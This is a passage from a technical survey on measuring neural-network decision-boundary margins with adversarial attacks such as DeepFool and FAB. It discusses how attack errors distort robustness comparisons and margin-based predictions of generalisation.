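Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six automatic checks on an attack's run. The checks detect, for example, zero gradients, a search that stopped while still making progress, and a run that reached an adversarial input but returned a later point that isn't adversarial.

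An attack can pass most of these checks and still miss the nearest adversarial input. On the two-unit network, gradient descent from (1, 0) has a useful gradient, converges smoothly to the boundary and succeeds when the perturbation is unbounded, but it finds a distance of 2 when the true minimum is 0.744. Random sampling exposes the error, because at ε = 1 the attack finds nothing even though 7.5% of the points within that distance are misclassified. But random sampling, like FAB's random restarts, works here only because the network has two inputs.

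An attack implementation that wastes queries, like the ART version of APGD, can also make any network look more robust than it is. Cinà and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and that certification based on a weak attack may be invalid.

An inaccurate attack can still give a fair estimate of a defence's benefit if its error is similar with and without the defence. In the comparison with Reluplex, for example, the Carlini–Wagner attack's distances were too long, but they gave the average benefit of adversarial training almost exactly. Evaluations of distillation were misleading because distillation changed the attack's error much more than it changed the margin.

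### A fixed-budget distance read as a margin

Studies of the decision boundary can go wrong by using the wrong kind of attack, even though they have no defence to evaluate. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise the image at several scales. For each image, they used several general-purpose optimisers to look for the closest point where the two classes tie.

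For one image, they also minimised the loss for the wrong class within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, a standard way to make adversarial examples. The result was 0.494 from the image, while the closest point they found where two classes tied was 0.178 from it. Taking 0.494 as the margin would overestimate it by a factor of at least about 2.8.

Most of this error arises because the first search is a fixed-budget attack, which doesn't stop at the boundary but uses nearly all of the permitted distance to lower the loss further. The direction it found was only 12.7 degrees away from the direction of the closest tie. If the boundary were flat there, a line in that direction would cross it at a distance of 0.178 / cos 12.7° ≈ 0.182. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary confirm that the line crosses the boundary long before 0.494. A binary search along that line, which many minimum-norm attacks include, would probably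 have removed most of the error.

A fixed ε also gives little information about images further from a tie. Another image was 2.14 from its closest tie, so a search within 0.5 would find nothing and leave that distance unknown.

They also tested the affine formula. For margins below 0.01 it gave about half the distance they had found, and for larger margins it was sometimes too short by a factor of 20 or more. The direction of the gradient in that formula was more useful. Following it until the class changed gave distances only 6% too long on average, although for 7% of the images the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. Their own distances are also upper bounds, because the optimisation isn't convex. The different optimisers almost always agreed, which suggests that these distances are close to the true ones but doesn't prove it.

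### Margins during training

Mickisch and colleagues found that the decision boundary moved closer to the training images over most of training, though one might expect training to push it away. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images and averaged the distances in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance was very small before training, jumped after the first epoch and then declined over the next 39, even when accuracy had almost stopped improving. The average was about the same for training and test images.

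DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, so the low values late in training are more reliable than the early peak. The true margins at the end can't be larger than measured, but those after the first epoch might have been much smaller. The decline could therefore be an artefact only if DeepFool's overestimate shrank during training. This may be unlikely, since networks tend to become less like affine functions as they learn, but Mickisch and colleagues didn't test it. They recommend checking DeepFool's accuracy with stronger attacks or formal verification.

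Their second result is more vulnerable to this kind of error. When adversarial examples from projected gradient descent replaced half of each training batch, average margins stayed much higher than with ordinary training. For a fully connected MNIST network, the average ℓ2 margin was almost twice as large. Because the adversarial examples were built for ℓ∞, Mickisch and colleagues conclude that robustness can carry over from one norm to another.

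Croce and Hein's results give a reason to doubt the conclusion about norms. DeepFool's estimate of the average ℓ2 margin on MNIST rose by a factor of 4.4 with adversarial training in ℓ∞, while FAB's rose by only 12%. An error of this kind could easily account for a doubling. The results don't refute the conclusion, though, because these aren't the networks that Mickisch and colleagues trained.

A third finding is that, within a single network, misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. (Under DeepFool's definition, misclassified images can have positive margins too.) An attack that overestimated every distance by the same factor would have given the same result.

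### Margins and generalisation

In simpler classifiers such as support vector machines, a large margin is associated with good performance on new data. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, asked whether this is also true of deep networks. They used the networks from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a NeurIPS 2020 competition that provides 550 trained image classifiers in eight groups. Networks in a group share a dataset but differ in settings such as depth, width and batch size. All of them fit their training data almost perfectly, so the task is to predict which ones do best on test images, using only the networks and their training data.

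For each network they averaged the margin over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order of these averages with the order of test accuracies. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ordinary input margins, estimated with the affine formula, had an average correlation of 0.24, which means that they ordered about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

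They then restricted the directions in which they measured the margin. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training images vary most. They kept only the first three to eight of these, depending on the dataset, and looked for the closest boundary point that can be reached by moving along them. If the rows of a matrix P are these directions, the affine formula becomes

(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖₂,

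where i is the correct class and j a rival. A version of DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly, taking a quarter of each step and keeping the pixels within the valid range. The average correlation of these constrained margins was 0.66, or about 83% of pairs in the right order.

The idea is that the nearest boundary point often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are always black. A network may change its prediction when some of them turn grey, but no test image looks like that, so this weakness doesn't lower its test accuracy.

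The competition's score, conditional mutual information, is meant to exclude correlations that only reflect the networks' settings. On the four groups that Mouton and colleagues had not used to develop their method, constrained margins averaged 27.0 on this score, compared with 23.6 for the best earlier method they cite. Constrained margins work less well when networks differ in depth. For example, margin and accuracy were related differently in networks with two convolutional layers than in networks with six, so a margin that was large for one depth could be ordinary for the other.

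### Is the estimate or the quantity at fault?

Ordinary margins may correlate poorly with accuracy because the estimates are poor, or because even the true margins don't predict accuracy well. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested the first explanation with a more careful version of DeepFool that can step back after crossing the boundary. The table gives the rank correlations for each group of networks.

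| Dataset | Ordinary margin, affine formula | Ordinary margin, DeepFool (2023) | Ordinary margin, DeepFool (2024) | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.24 | 0.80 |
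| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.19 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

With full-length steps, the 2024 version had an average correlation of 0.26. Quarter-length steps found closer boundary points, but the correlation fell to 0.19. Mouton concludes that inaccurate distances aren't the main reason ordinary margins fail to predict accuracy.

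The results for constrained margins support this. Replacing the affine formula with DeepFool raised their average correlation from 0.58 to 0.66. If ordinary margins were just as informative, one would expect them to benefit from better estimates too. As Mouton and colleagues allowed more directions, the correlation also fell gradually towards that of ordinary margins.

The evidence for ordinary margins is doubtful even in the groups where they seemed to work. For the house-number networks, ordinary margins had a rank correlation of 0.68, close to the 0.70 for margins measured in the first hidden layer. But ordinary margins scored only 6 for conditional mutual information, compared with 37 for the hidden-layer margins, which suggests that much of the ordinary margins' correlation comes from the networks' settings.

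Estimation error did matter in two groups of CINIC-10 networks, however. In one group, the correlation was 0.22 with the 2023 version of DeepFool and 0.64 with the 2024 version. In the other, it was −0.04 and 0.44. This is probably because the 2023 version stopped too early. Both versions stop when the distance changes by less than a fixed threshold, but pixel values in these two groups have a smaller scale, so their margins are about ten times smaller. The 2023 version used the same threshold for every group, while the 2024 version used a threshold ten times smaller.

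Mouton's conclusion also depends on estimates that may share an error, since they all linearise the network and were not checked with an exact solver. On the two-unit network, smaller steps from (1, 0) would still lead to (3, 0). The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, that the margin is the wrong quantity for this purpose, but settling the question would require exact distances for at least some of the networks.

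A poor estimate of the ordinary margin can be the exact value of the constrained margin. For the two-unit network, DeepFool returns 2 at (1, 0), which is not the ordinary margin but would be exactly the constrained margin if the data varied only along x₁.

### Ranking inputs and comparing networks

Suppose an attack's distance is always a times the true margin in network A and b times the true margin in network B. The estimates then rank the inputs within each network correctly, however large a and b are. But the ratio of A's estimated margin to B's is a/b times the true ratio, so it is correct only when a and b are equal. If the less robust network has a sufficiently larger factor than the other, it will appear more robust.

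The overestimates in UG100 were nearly constant within each network, and their averages ranged from 0.26% to 8.76%. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two networks only if their true margins were within about 8.5% of each other. DeepFool's errors varied much more across Croce and Hein's MNIST networks. Its distances were 1.13 times FAB's on the ordinary network and 4.4 times FAB's on the adversarially trained one. If FAB's distances were close to the true margins on both, DeepFool could rank the adversarially trained network above the ordinary one even if the ordinary one's true margins were three times as large.

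Mouton found both kinds of error. Stopping DeepFool earlier changed the average distance by nearly the same amount on each of ten CIFAR-10 networks, so their ranking by distance stayed the same. Compared with DeepFool, the affine formula overestimated the average distance on all ten of these networks, but it was fairly accurate on ten CINIC-10 networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had found that the same formula severely underestimated distances, so even the direction of its error depends on the network.

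Ranking the inputs of a single network by estimated distance is reliable only if the error is uniform or grows with the margin. On the two-unit network, DeepFool gives a distance of 1 from (2, 0) and 2.5 from (0.5, 0.4), but the true margins are 0.620 and 0.409. The second input looks safer because it is further from the line x₁ = 3, although it is very close to the region where the second unit switches on. Even a uniform overestimate can mislead when the size of the margin matters. If every distance is 10% too long, the ranking is correct, but an input with a measured margin of 0.32 is not safe against changes of 0.3.

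Running two different attacks on each network can reveal, without an exact solver, whether their errors vary between networks. If each attack had the same relative error on every network, the ratio of their distances would be constant. When the ratio changes from 1.13 on one network to 4.4 on another, at least one attack's relative error has changed, and its distances can't be used to compare the two networks. A constant ratio suggests that the errors are even but doesn't prove it, because two similar attacks may miss the same part of the boundary.
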